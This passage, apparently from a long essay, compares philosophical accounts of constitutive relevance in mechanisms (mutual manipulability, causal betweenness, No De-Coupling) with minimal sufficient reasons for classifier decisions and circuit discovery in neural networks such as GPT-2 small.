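- **Matching:** the neuron's activity is of the same kind in all of these experiments, and its strength falls in overlapping ranges.

The activation experiment replaces the old top-down test. The experimenter intervenes on the touch, which is a separate event from the neuron's firing, so the experiment is an ordinary causal one and the fat-handedness objection does not apply.

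The account requires matching because "activation" can refer to different things. A touch might make the neuron fire in oscillating bursts, while the experimenter's current makes it fire steadily at 80 pulses per second. The same problem arises if the output is the neuron's death. Brushing the head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill it, but no amount of brushing will. The firing rates that brushing causes are therefore different from the rates that cause death. Craver and colleagues admit that they can't yet say in general how much overlap is enough.

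For the alarm, the stimulation experiment works on part A only if B is already on and C is off. An engineer who tries it in state 16, with everything off, gets no response. This doesn't show that A is irrelevant, because the experiments are meant to be sufficient for relevance but not necessary. Craver and colleagues also accept other evidence, such as the order of events or the absence of a synapse between two neurons.

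They also deal with chance more easily than regularity theorists do. In 1956 Hans Reichenbach had defined betweenness with probabilities. Roughly, B lies between A and C if

Pr(C | B) > Pr(C | A) and Pr(C | A ∧ B) = Pr(C | B)

where Pr(C | B) is the probability of C given B. Wesley Salmon objected that a chain of causes can run through an unhelpful link. Suppose that a shot at goal has an even chance of going in. It bounces off the referee's head, which cuts the chance to one in ten, and it goes in anyway. The bounce lowered the probability of a goal, yet it was plainly part of how the ball got there. Craver and colleagues therefore require a continuous process in which each stage helps to produce the next, whatever it does to the odds. In the faulty alarm that responds nine times out of ten, A and B are constituents on the nine occasions, and nobody has to look for a loose wire.

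The weak point is the term "produce", which they leave undefined. They concede that theories of production have trouble with mechanisms that work by inhibition or disconnection, and such mechanisms are common in biology. Couch's definition similarly relies on an unexplained notion of realization.

### The critique of 2025

The new account spread quickly. Baumgartner and Casini list philosophers of medicine, biology and extended cognition who have adopted it, but argue in their 2025 paper that adopting it was a mistake. They say the account abandons both of Craver's original aims, which were to describe a relation distinct from causation and to separate constituents from non-constituents.

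On causation, they argue that the experiments no longer involve the phenomenon, which is now the relation between input and output. Touching the worm changes the input, and inhibiting the neuron changes the output, but neither changes the relation between them. Changing that would require something like rewiring the worm's brain. Only a chain of ordinary causes is left, and looking for constituents is just looking for the intermediate causes in that chain.

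Craver and colleagues have a partial answer. The neuron's firing is part of the whole process from touch to backing up, and they follow David Lewis in holding that nothing causes a whole that contains it. So the relation between the firing and the process is not causal, even though the firing has causes and effects inside the process. This is correct, but it applies to the middle link in any causal chain. It preserves the distinction between the two relations without showing that constitutive explanation adds anything to a causal explanation that includes the intermediate steps.

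The complaint that the new criterion draws no line between relevant and irrelevant parts starts from the fact that the matched experiments are sufficient for relevance but not necessary, so failing one doesn't show that a part is irrelevant. Baumgartner and Casini point out that the criterion therefore can't exclude the increase in blood flow during a mental task, which Craver excluded in 2007, or show that an explanation lists too much. For the same reason, it can support the claim that a device outside the body is part of someone's thinking but can't refute it. They cite Smart (2022), who uses the criterion to argue that a wearable holographic display can be part of someone's thinking.

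The criticism is sound for the experiments but not for the definition. The warmth in the calculator does not help produce the sum on the display, so it is not causally between the key press and the sum. Cooling the calculator while it works gives good evidence of this. Causal betweenness distinguishes constituents from everything else, provided that the phrase has a clear meaning.

Baumgartner and Casini argue that if constitutive relevance means only that the part lies on a causal path from input to output, then the activation experiment and either one of the other two are enough to establish it. The remaining experiment and the matching condition are then unnecessary.

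Perhaps it means that influence actually passes from the input through the part to the output. A path does not guarantee this. They borrow an example in which a drug lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain threshold makes hair grow. If the drug never gets testosterone below the threshold, it never makes hair grow, although each link in the path is real. The matching condition seems designed for such cases, but they construct one that gets past it. In everyday terms, imagine a device with a dial and two parts, F and G, where G is on exactly when the input is on:

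| Dial | F is on | Output is on | Successful experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always, unless someone prevents it | when F and G are both on | inhibition: with the input on, preventing F stops the output |
| 2 | only if someone forces it on | when F is on | stimulation: forcing F on produces the output |
| 3 | when the input is on | when G is on | activation: F comes on with the input, and the output occurs |

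F passes every experiment, and its values match because F is either on or off. But the input makes no difference to F when the dial is at 1 or 2, and F makes no difference to the output when the dial is at 3, so the input never affects the output through F.

The example works only because the engineer turns the dial between experiments. Craver's 2007 clauses tied both tests to the conditions that the explanation is about, but the 2021 version omits that phrase. If the phrase is restored and the dial stays fixed, F fails at every setting, as long as activation means that the input changes F, not merely that F is on. So the problem seems to be in the wording and easy to correct. The charge of redundancy still applies after the correction, because with the dial fixed, the inhibition and activation experiments are enough for parts that are either on or off.

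The bicycle's bottom bracket is harder to deal with. Craver and colleagues count it as a constituent, but pedalling, the input, does not affect it, so it can't be causally between the input and the output. Baumgartner and Casini compare the bracket to the oxygen in a forest fire. The match needs oxygen to start the fire but doesn't cause the oxygen to be there.

If standing conditions also count as constituents, gravity becomes one. Counting only those that are parts of the bicycle requires the acting object S, which the new account dropped. Craver and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that there may be more than one way to lie causally between an input and an output, but until someone explains the other way, they would do better to give up the bracket.

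### Constitution as the link that nobody can break

Baumgartner and Casini had published their own theory in 2017. They call it No De-Coupling, and it turns the fat-handedness objection into a definition. If nobody can change a phenomenon without also changing its constituents, perhaps that is what makes them its constituents. A part is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to some set of factors for which the following hold:

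- **Parthood:** whenever the members of the set occur together, they are part of an instance of the phenomenon in space and time.
- **Coupling:** every cause of the phenomenon is also a cause of at least one member of the set, and this would no longer be true if one dropped any member.
- **No de-coupling:** adding further causes to the analysis never breaks the coupling.

In the alarm, anything that changes the response also changes A, B or C. One can't drop A from the set of these three parts, because switching A on while B is on and C is off starts the response without changing B or C. The same goes for B and C, and adding D would be superfluous. The theory therefore picks out the same three parts as the minimal theory.

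A researcher can never observe that a coupling is unbreakable. She can only keep looking for a cause that changes the phenomenon without changing any of the parts in the proposed set. If she finds one, that set is wrong, although any single member might still belong to another set. If she keeps failing, a purely causal model fits all her data but doesn't explain why every new cause affects both the phenomenon and its parts, whereas a model that includes constitution does. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that one infers constitution as the best explanation of the failures.

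Krickel questions whether scientists make this kind of inference, and points out that a sceptic may ask why anyone should look for an extra relation if a causal explanation of each experiment is always available. She also objects to treating a phenomenon as a single variable. A nerve impulse rises, peaks and declines, and different channels matter for each phase, so learning that a channel is coupled to "the impulse" doesn't tell a neuroscientist which phase it explains. Treating each phase as a separate phenomenon can meet that objection, and regularity theorists, who treat a phenomenon as either present or absent, have to do the same. Baumgartner and Casini cite two later studies that found their theory more faithful to scientific practice than Craver's.

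The requirement that no member be superfluous causes more trouble. Their main example is a moving car, whose constituents they list as the running engine, the transmission and the turning wheels. But whatever changes the car's movement by way of the engine also changes the turning of the wheels. The wheels alone are therefore coupled to the movement, and the engine is superfluous in any set that contains them. The engine is not superfluous only if the set's other members change when the brakes are applied but not when the engine slows down. Harbecke avoids the same problem by dividing mechanisms into slices, and No De-Coupling seems to need something similar.

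The air conditioning runs off the engine but contributes nothing to the movement, and Baumgartner and Casini exclude it because the set is still coupled without it. If the air conditioning always ran with the engine, though, one could just as well drop the engine and keep the air conditioning. The engine is the one to keep because someone can start the car with the air conditioning off. Excluding the calculator's warmth requires a similar case, such as a sum done while a fan keeps the calculator cool. It is enough that someone could use the fan, because their theory requires that the coupling *cannot* be broken. This is an advantage over a regularity theory restricted to actual cases.

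Their verdict on the bicycle bracket follows from their theory, but the reason they give in the 2025 paper seems to be a mistake. They write that the bracket and the movement are independent of each other and so have no common causes. Earlier in the same paper they say, correctly, that the bracket influences the movement and that the *pedalling*, not the movement, is independent of the bracket. Pulling out the bracket is a common cause, since it changes the bracket and stops the bicycle. They could say instead that the bracket is superfluous because the spindle stops turning whenever the bracket fails. This would also answer Krickel's worry that the theory admits background conditions such as a beating heart, since the nerve cells stop when the heart does. But the same reasoning threatened to exclude the engine.

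They also argue that their relation is distinctly non-causal. They say that theories of causation define it by the existence of something, such as a possible intervention that makes a difference, whereas their theory defines constitution by the non-existence of a cause that would break the coupling. That description of causation fits Woodward's theory but not regularity theories, on which a sufficient condition has to be followed by its effect in every case. Baumgartner and Falk even require a cause to stay in a minimal theory after every suitable addition of factors, which has the same form as the requirement that no addition ever breaks the coupling.

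### Verdicts on five kinds of case

The table compares the accounts. The regularity column follows Harbecke's definition with half (a) of the parthood clause, and the mutual manipulability column follows Craver's 2007 clauses.

| Case | Regularity theory | Mutual manipulability | Causal betweenness | No De-Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms running at once (kidneys) | constituents, if each sometimes works alone | no effect of removing one unless the other is off | constituents, though inhibition experiments miss them | constituents |
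| Idle part that always accompanies a working part (warmth) | constituent, unless laws or counterfactuals exclude it | fails the bottom-up test | not a constituent | not a constituent, if the phenomenon could change without it |
| Part that only shifts the probability of the phenomenon | not a constituent, unless a further factor completes the guarantee | passes the bottom-up test, if a changed probability counts as a change | constituent, if the process runs through it | can be a constituent, since causes need not guarantee their effects |
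| Phenomenon that nobody can set independently of its parts | no difficulty | top-down test impossible | experimenter sets the input instead | the defining mark of constitution |
| Standing condition (bottom bracket) | constituent, if it lies inside the phenomenon | fails the top-down test | constituent for Craver and colleagues, but not on the plain meaning of "between" | not a constituent |

The three definitions agree about the kidneys, and the only difficulty is with the experiments. Baumgartner and Casini add that the two kidneys may not belong to the same set. In someone with two healthy kidneys, anything that stops plasma regulation has to stop both, so each kidney on its own is already coupled to that regulation. Cases like this fit the view that regularities define constitutive relevance and manipulations test for it.

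No further experiment can settle whether the bracket is constitutively relevant, because everyone already agrees that pedalling leaves it unchanged and that the bicycle won't go without it. The same is true of a part that only shifts probabilities, once researchers know the probabilities. In these cases the accounts disagree about what constitution is, and a philosopher has to choose between them on other grounds. The regularity theory does worse with parts that make a phenomenon likely without guaranteeing it, because such parts are common and nobody would leave them out of an explanation. It matters less which account is right about the bracket, because a mechanic will list it in any case, and doing so is compatible with calling it a background condition.

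Kistler criticizes both camps. He argues that if constituents are just causal intermediates, the 2021 account has no levels, only chains of causes at some fundamental level. Craver and colleagues had already denied this, arguing that the whole process is at a higher level than its parts. Kistler also criticizes a 2020 proposal by Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, who tried to make a single experiment sufficient for constitution by requiring a manipulation that directly changes at most one activity on each lower level, at the same moment as the phenomenon. He replies that mechanisms whose parts act in a chain or in parallel generally don't allow such manipulations, and that scientists seldom measure two activities simultaneously.

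He proposes to build models in two steps. Researchers first make a purely causal model for each candidate part from the usual top-down and bottom-up experiments. They then merge these models into one and use what they know about each variable, and about where and when things happen, to decide which links are constitutive. Harbecke's method works in much the same way in practice.

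## Minimal sufficient reasons in classifiers

Computer scientists arrived at minimal sufficient conditions while trying to explain the outputs of classifiers. A classifier assigns every input to a class. For example, a program might read application forms and return "admit" or "reject". If each feature of the input is either on or off, a classifier with two classes can be written as a Boolean formula, however complicated the program is. We can therefore ask, as with the alarm device, which features of a particular application were enough to determine the result.

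The logical tools for answering that question already existed. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) lists their earlier uses in simplifying electrical circuits, diagnosing faulty devices and finding the smallest combinations of events that could make a system fail.

### Implicants and sufficient reasons

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use the following terms:

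- A literal is a feature or its negation, such as A or ¬A.
- An implicant of a formula is a consistent conjunction of literals that guarantees the formula.
- A prime implicant is an implicant that would no longer guarantee the formula if any literal were dropped.
- A sufficient reason for an output is a prime implicant of that output which is also true of the input in question.

An implicant is thus a sufficient condition, and a prime implicant is a minimal sufficient condition. A prime implicant can contain only literals, so it cannot include the condition "D is absent or A is present", which earlier allowed an idle part to be included.

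The alarm can be treated as a classifier with inputs A, B, C and D and output P. The prime implicants of P are A ∧ B and C. In state 1 all four inputs are on, so both prime implicants are true and both are sufficient reasons for the output. State 2 has the same two sufficient reasons, because D appears in neither. In state 6, where A and C are on and B is off, the only sufficient reason is C. Extending Harbecke's definition to single occasions gave the same result, that A contributes nothing in state 6.

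Outputs of "no response" also have sufficient reasons. In state 7, A and D are on and the device is silent. The sufficient reason is ¬B ∧ ¬C, since the alarm cannot go off when B and C are both off. Harbecke does not allow an absence to be a constituent, but an absence can be a reason for an output.

Darwiche and Hirth's example is a college that admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and also has applied before, has good grades, or has work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. His admission has two sufficient reasons, the exam with the earlier application and the exam with the work experience. Passing the exam is part of both, so he would have been rejected if he had failed it. Darwiche and Hirth call the disjunction of all the sufficient reasons the complete reason. They say a decision was made "because" of a set of features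 only if that set is its sole sufficient reason, so in their usage one can't say that Greg got in because of his work experience.

### From voting records to neural networks

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced sufficient reasons under the name "PI-explanations" (PI for prime implicant). They worked with classifiers that calculate the probability of a class and answer "yes" if it passes a threshold. They converted each classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that gives the same answer as the classifier for every input, and extracted the prime implicants from the diagram.

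One of their classifiers predicted the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, it had 30 sufficient reasons. The two shortest contained nine votes each, so the other seven could have gone either way without changing the prediction. Over all possible voting records, the classifier had 506 sufficient reasons, each containing 9 to 13 votes.

The diagram produced by the conversion can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoided the conversion by describing the classifier as a set of constraints and giving these to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. Their "abductive explanations" have the same definition as sufficient reasons. They also trained four small neural networks on the voting data. In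 these networks, the sufficient reasons for the same Republican's classification contained only three to five votes.

Ignatiev and colleagues call this result impressive and suggest that neural networks may generalize better. But a sufficient reason describes a classifier rather than the world. A classifier that labeled everyone "Republican" would have a sufficient reason containing no votes, so a shorter reason doesn't show that a classifier has learned anything about Republicans.

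### Freeing one input at a time

With only four inputs, one can look up in a table whether a condition is sufficient. A picture of 784 pixels, each black or white, would need a table of 2⁷⁸⁴ rows. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore use a solver for each check:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, so that it may take any value.
3. Search for values of the free features that would change the output.
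4. If there are none, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
5. Go on to the next feature until each has had its turn.

The features still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason. One pass is enough, because if freeing a feature could change the output when few others were free, it can also do so when more are free.

The solver needs an exact description of the network. In the networks that Ignatiev and colleagues used, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. They describe each unit with a few linear constraints and one on/off variable for the sign of the sum. For step 3, they also require that the fixed features keep their values and that the network's output differs. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the fixed features guarantee the output.

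The result can depend on the order of deletion, as it did with the factors in the alarm's table. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. When they freed pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the sufficient reason consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom of the picture. When they began with the pixels furthest from the centre, they got a different set. Both sets are correct, but a person who sees only one might think the network ignores half the picture.

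### Changes that flip the output

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that would have to change for the output to change. State 1 has two, {A, C} and {B, C}, and removing either set stops the response.

A set "hits" another if they share at least one member. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that hit every sufficient reason, and that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that hit every contrastive explanation. In the alarm, the contrastive explanation {A, C} hits the sufficient reason {A, B} through A and the sufficient reason {C} through C. Both sufficient reasons also hit each of the contrastive explanations {A, C} and {B, C}.

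They derive the result from Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosis in the 1980s, but it can also be shown directly. If a change leaves all the features in some sufficient reason unchanged, that reason still guarantees the output. So a change that flips the output must alter at least one feature in every sufficient reason. Conversely, if a set contains at least one feature from every sufficient reason, the features outside the set don't include any complete sufficient reason. They therefore don't guarantee the output, and some change to the features in the set will flip it.

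Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, obtain both lists from the complete reason. For state 1 this is (A ∧ B) ∨ C, which is equivalent to

(A ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ C)

The first formula displays the sufficient reasons and the second displays the contrastive explanations.

The two lists can differ in length. The device described earlier sends a signal when at least ten of its twenty relays are closed. If exactly ten are closed, the signal has one sufficient reason, containing all ten, and ten contrastive explanations of one relay each. If all twenty are closed, it has 184,756 sufficient reasons of ten relays each and 167,960 contrastive explanations of eleven relays each.

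*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a feature therefore belongs to some sufficient reason if and only if it belongs to some contrastive explanation. This bears on the dispute between regularity and manipulability theorists. For any one state of a device whose parts can vary independently, a regularity theorist who lists every minimal sufficient condition present in that state will name the same parts as an experimenter who finds every minimal combination of changes that stops the phenomenon. This explains the earlier finding that the smallest removals from state 1 include all and only the constituents.

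### How hard the search is

A sufficient reason is minimal if one can't drop anything from it, but a different one may still be shorter. In state 1 both reasons are minimal, and C is the smallest. How hard it is to find each kind depends on the classifier:

| Classifier | Some minimal reason | A smallest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer network (perceptron) | easy | easy |
| Decision tree | easy | NP-hard |
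| Network with several layers | one solver query per feature, each potentially slow | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

A problem is "easy" if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Nobody knows a method this fast for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems are thought to be harder still. The extra difficulty comes from having to find a small set of features such that *every* setting of the remaining features gives the same output, so even checking a guess can take very long.

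The results for smallest reasons come from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). Finding a smallest reason is easy for a perceptron because it adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so one can rank the features by importance and fix the top ones. For decision trees, *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) calls the contrast between minimal and smallest reasons stark.

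Even finding a nearly smallest sufficient reason is hard in the worst case. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) summarizes proofs that, for both neural networks and decision trees, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. The set of all d features is already at most d times larger than the smallest, so this rules out almost any useful guarantee. A particular trained network may still be much easier.

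### Networks and run times

In the 2018 experiments with handwritten digits, the networks had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units and distinguished only two digits. Finding a minimal reason took 53 seconds on average, and the reason contained about 64 per cent of the 784 pixels. Ignatiev and colleagues did not find any smallest reasons within an hour.

Researchers have since moved on to larger networks, mostly by weakening the requirement so that each free pixel varies only slightly around its actual value, rather than taking any value. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use this weaker requirement and also shrink the network by merging units that behave alike. They then calculate a range that must contain the original network's output. Any set of features that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If a set isn't sufficient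 for the small network, they look for a counterexample in the original network, and if they don't find one, they split some of the merged units and try again.

This cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for a handwritten digit, and from six and a half hours to just under three for a photograph of a traffic sign. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that methods for proving things about networks are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

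*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by freeing many features together. It calculates an upper limit on how much each freed pixel could help a rival class, then adds up these limits. If the total can't overcome the lead of the actual class, the whole batch is safe to free. Testing each feature separately can't establish this. In state 1 of the alarm, for example, freeing either A or C alone is safe, but freeing both allows the output to change. Because *FAME* relies on upper limits, it may keep pixels that an exact solver would free.

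The table compares FAME with VeriX+, an earlier method that uses an exact solver. It gives the average number of features in a reason and the average time in seconds:

| Network | VeriX+: features | VeriX+: time | FAME: features | FAME: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
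| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole picture. Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently finds smaller sets, but its sets were larger for the third network. It was faster on all four. They also report what they believe to be the first formal explanations for ResNet-2B, a deeper network that classifies small colour photographs. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) applies a related method to other networks of this family. Its guarantee is different, since it concerns changes towards one particular rival class, and the paper still describes the amount of computation required as a key challenge.

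The sufficient reasons of about 500 pixels in 2018 and 122 in 2026 are not directly comparable, because the 2018 ones met a stricter condition. In 2018 the fixed pixels guaranteed the output whatever values the others took. For the digits in the table, the others could move by only 0.05, which is a twentieth of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. The averages also leave out pictures whose output could not change under changes that small, since the empty set is already sufficient for them.

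### Almost sufficient

Another way to weaken the requirement is to ask only that the fixed features make the output likely. If every setting of the free inputs is equally probable, A alone is sufficient with probability 0.75, because the alarm responds in six of the eight states where A is on. This equals A's consistency in Coincidence Analysis if each state occurs once in the data.

The weaker requirement does not make the problem easier. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) showed that deciding whether a probably sufficient set of limited size exists is among the hardest problems in the class NP^PP, where checking a guess can require counting over all settings of the free features. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding even a minimal set of this kind for a decision tree is NP-hard, although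 finding a minimal strictly sufficient set is easy.

State 5 of the alarm, where A is on and B is off, suggests why. Fixing A gives a response with probability 0.75, but fixing B as well lowers this to 0.5, because the response then depends entirely on C. The one-pass deletion method relies on a sufficient set staying sufficient when more features are fixed. This is always true of strict sufficiency but not of probable sufficiency, so the method may stop too early.

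In practice people estimate the probabilities by sampling. In the comparison by Bassan and colleagues, a popular program called Anchors took about half a second per digit. But its sets were strictly sufficient for at most a quarter of the digits and for 3 per cent of the pictures in another collection, even though the pixels outside them could vary only slightly. Anchors doesn't aim at strict sufficiency, but a user who reads its output as a guarantee will usually be wrong.

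Probable sufficiency also does not solve the regularity theorist's problem with chance. It describes uncertainty about the inputs of a deterministic classifier. But the faulty alarm responds only nine times out of ten when A and B are on, so its response is uncertain even when every listed input is fixed.

### Reasons and constituents

Minimal sufficient reasons can be compared with constitution because their definitions share a logical form. This comparison is an interpretation of the definitions, not a result from computer science.

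A sufficient reason usually consists of a classifier's inputs, which are causes of its output. The brightness of a pixel helps cause the answer "7", much as Mackie's short circuit helps cause a fire. The definition of a sufficient reason has no equivalent of the parthood clause that Harbecke uses to exclude causes.

A sufficient reason also explains a single output, whereas a minimal theory covers all the cases in which a phenomenon occurs. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) similarly treats being a prime implicant as a global property of the classifier and an abductive explanation as local. Collecting the sufficient reasons for every input with the same output gives all the prime implicants of that output. Deleting the superfluous disjuncts from their disjunction then gives a minimal theory.

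Darwiche and Hirth have a reason to keep conditions that a minimal theory deletes. If a device responds when A and B are both on, or when A is off and C is on, a minimal theory omits B ∧ C as superfluous. But when all three are on, B ∧ C is a sufficient reason for the response. Someone who wants to know what would have happened without A needs that condition, and Darwiche and Hirth warn that leaving out such conditions can make explanations incomplete.

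Regularity theorists delete superfluous disjuncts partly to exclude by-products, such as the warmth inside the calculator. Computer scientists can exclude them in another way, because they usually consider every combination of inputs, including those that never occur. For example, a classifier might receive three readings from the disposable-battery calculator: whether the main chip is running (K), whether the backup chip is running (Y) and whether it is warm inside (H). The classifier returns "adding" if K or Y is on. In practice H is on exactly when K is, but the classifier would return "not adding" if H were on and both chips were off. So H is not in any sufficient reason. If only the combinations that occur were allowed, H alone would be a sufficient reason for "adding" whenever the calculator is warm.

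The clearest advantage of classifiers over calculators and rats is that we can work out from a classifier's formula or weights what it would do with an untested input. This requires neither a physical experiment nor a theory of laws. Classifiers also easily satisfy the other premises of Harbecke's method. The inputs determine the output, and if the list of inputs is complete, no untested factor can differ between two runs of the same network.

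A solver that considers impossible combinations, however, may keep a pixel fixed only because of a meaningless pattern that no camera will produce. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* excludes such patterns by adding constraints on the inputs. Another way to exclude them is to allow only small changes. Both methods set a range of cases, as Mackie's causal field does. The reasons include pixels that matter only for such patterns if the range is too wide, while by-products can return, or nothing can count as a reason, if it is too narrow.

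Some of the differences disappear if the variables are units inside the network. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) takes a step in this direction by replacing input features with concepts and erasing them algorithmically. When the variables are units, the members of a sufficient set are parts of the system. If the phenomenon is the network's whole process of turning an input into an output, their activity takes place within that process, so half (a) of the parthood clause can be satisfied. The units in one layer of a simple feedforward network also form a slice in Harbecke's sense, because none acts on another.

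A set of units that is sufficient for one picture explains only one output, so a claim about how the network recognizes sevens in general would require many pictures. The question of range is also harder for hidden units than for pictures, because people have some idea of which pictures are possible but much less idea of which combinations of activity in a hidden layer a real picture could produce.

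## Minimal sufficient circuits in trained networks

Researchers often explain a behaviour of a trained network by proposing a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that they take to be the mechanism of that behaviour. They usually claim that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and contains nothing superfluous, so a circuit looks like a minimal sufficient condition made of parts.

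The language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model contains many attention heads, which move information from one word to another. To test whether a few heads and connections produce this completion, researchers run the model on the sentence and ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. That means replacing the activations (the numbers that components pass on) with zeros, an average, random noise, or the activations from a slightly different sentence, such as one in which Alice gives the drink. If the model still completes the sentence with "Mary", the circuit is sufficient.

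Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three standards for judging a circuit:

- Faithfulness: with everything else ablated, the circuit's output is close to the whole network's.
- Completeness: the circuit includes everything that matters to the behaviour. The original test knocks the same components out of the circuit and the network and checks whether the two still behave alike. A simpler test ablates the circuit and checks whether the behaviour disappears.
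- Minimality, which they call sparsity: the circuit is as small as possible.

Faithfulness corresponds to sufficiency, minimality to non-redundancy, and completeness to including the alternative conditions. Suppose we ablate parts of the alarm by setting them to 0 in state 1, where every part is on. C alone is a faithful and minimal circuit, and so are A and B together. Neither circuit is complete, because the response remains when we remove only that circuit.

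However, including a part in a circuit means leaving it free to react to the input, not switching it on. A circuit that has to match the alarm in all sixteen states, instead of just one, must contain A, B and C, and there is only one minimal circuit. So a circuit for a single input resembles one disjunct of a minimal theory, whereas a circuit that works for all inputs resembles the list of all the constituents.

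### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues sort the connections in a circuit by how their effects combine at the component that receives them. At an AND gate the receiver needs all of its senders, at an OR gate it needs only one, and at an ADDER gate each sender contributes a separate amount.

They compare two ways of experimenting. Noising starts with the normal sentence and replaces one activation at a time with a corrupted one. Denoising starts with the corrupted sentence and restores one normal activation at a time. For a gate with two senders, the results are:

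| Gate | Noising one sender | Denoising one sender |
|---|---|---|
| AND | output changes | no change |
| OR | no change | output changes |
| ADDER | output changes | output changes |

Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they can miss OR gates. A method that deletes connections one after another keeps one sender of each OR gate, but the order of deletion determines which. Chen and colleagues therefore use both noising and denoising. They classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do.

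Chen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including the one about Mary and John. Removing circuits found with both procedures damaged the model's performance more than removing circuits of the same size found with noising alone, so the combined circuits were more complete. The combined circuits also varied less across 30 random seeds for each method. On the Mary and John task, with one method and circuits of 1,000 connections, the noising circuits differed from each other by about 90 more connections, on average, than the combined ones did.

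The gates also fit the heads' functions. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, which suggests that these heads can replace each other. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For instance, heads that continue a repeated pattern need information from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that look at the previous word. ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

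The classification is less secure than these results suggest. It depends on how many connections each procedure keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some ADDER connections look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues assume that both procedures should keep the same number. Their analysis of the gates also assumes that each receiver is connected directly to the output. The alarm has an AND gate inside an OR gate, and neither procedure finds A or B when parts are tested one at a time. Switching off any single part from state 1 changes nothing, and from state 16, where everything is off, only switching on C has an effect.

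Boolean conditions describe AND and OR gates well, but they have no direct counterpart to an ADDER gate. This is awkward for regularity theories if trained networks compute mostly with ADDER gates.

### Guarantees for a range of inputs

A circuit that matches the network on a few test inputs may fail on slightly different ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits with a proof that this can't happen within a specified range. They start with a few pictures and include every picture whose pixels each differ from one of these by at most a small amount ε. The first guarantee is that, for every picture z in this range,

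|circuit's output for z − network's output for z| ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance and the components outside the circuit have fixed values, usually zero. For a network that classifies pictures, the output is its score for the correct class.

The second guarantee concerns the replacement values. Zero is arbitrary, and a component may never produce it in normal use. Hadad and colleagues instead allow any values that the outside components would jointly take for some picture in the range, and the circuit must stay within the tolerance for all of them.

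To prove the first guarantee, they join the network to a copy of itself in which everything outside the circuit is fixed. Both receive the same picture. A verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output, then checks whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ. For the second guarantee, one copy runs the circuit on the original picture, while the other runs the whole network on a nearby picture and supplies the replacement values. Proving both guarantees at once takes three copies.

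To find a circuit, they apply the deletion procedure for sufficient reasons to the network's components, leaving out each one if they can prove that the guarantee still holds without it. For comparison, they also run the procedure with an ordinary test on the sample pictures instead of a proof.

They used four small vision networks. The first recognizes handwritten digits and has 31 units. The other three are convolutional, and their components are filters. They classify traffic signs (48 filters), classify small colour photographs (72 filters), and predict a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway (8 filters). Each circuit was for three pictures, all from one class in the classification networks. The averages for the first guarantee were:

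| Network | Tested on samples: size | Time (s) | Circuits that met the guarantee | Proved: size | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12.6 | 0.31 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 0.11 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| Photographs | 16.5 | 0.23 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| Taxiing | 5.8 | 0.01 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

All the circuits found with proofs necessarily met the guarantee. They were only slightly larger than the others, but finding them took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long. The low percentages for the ordinary circuits are more important, because they show that most of the circuits that passed a test on three pictures were not sufficient even for pictures that a person could hardly tell apart from those three.

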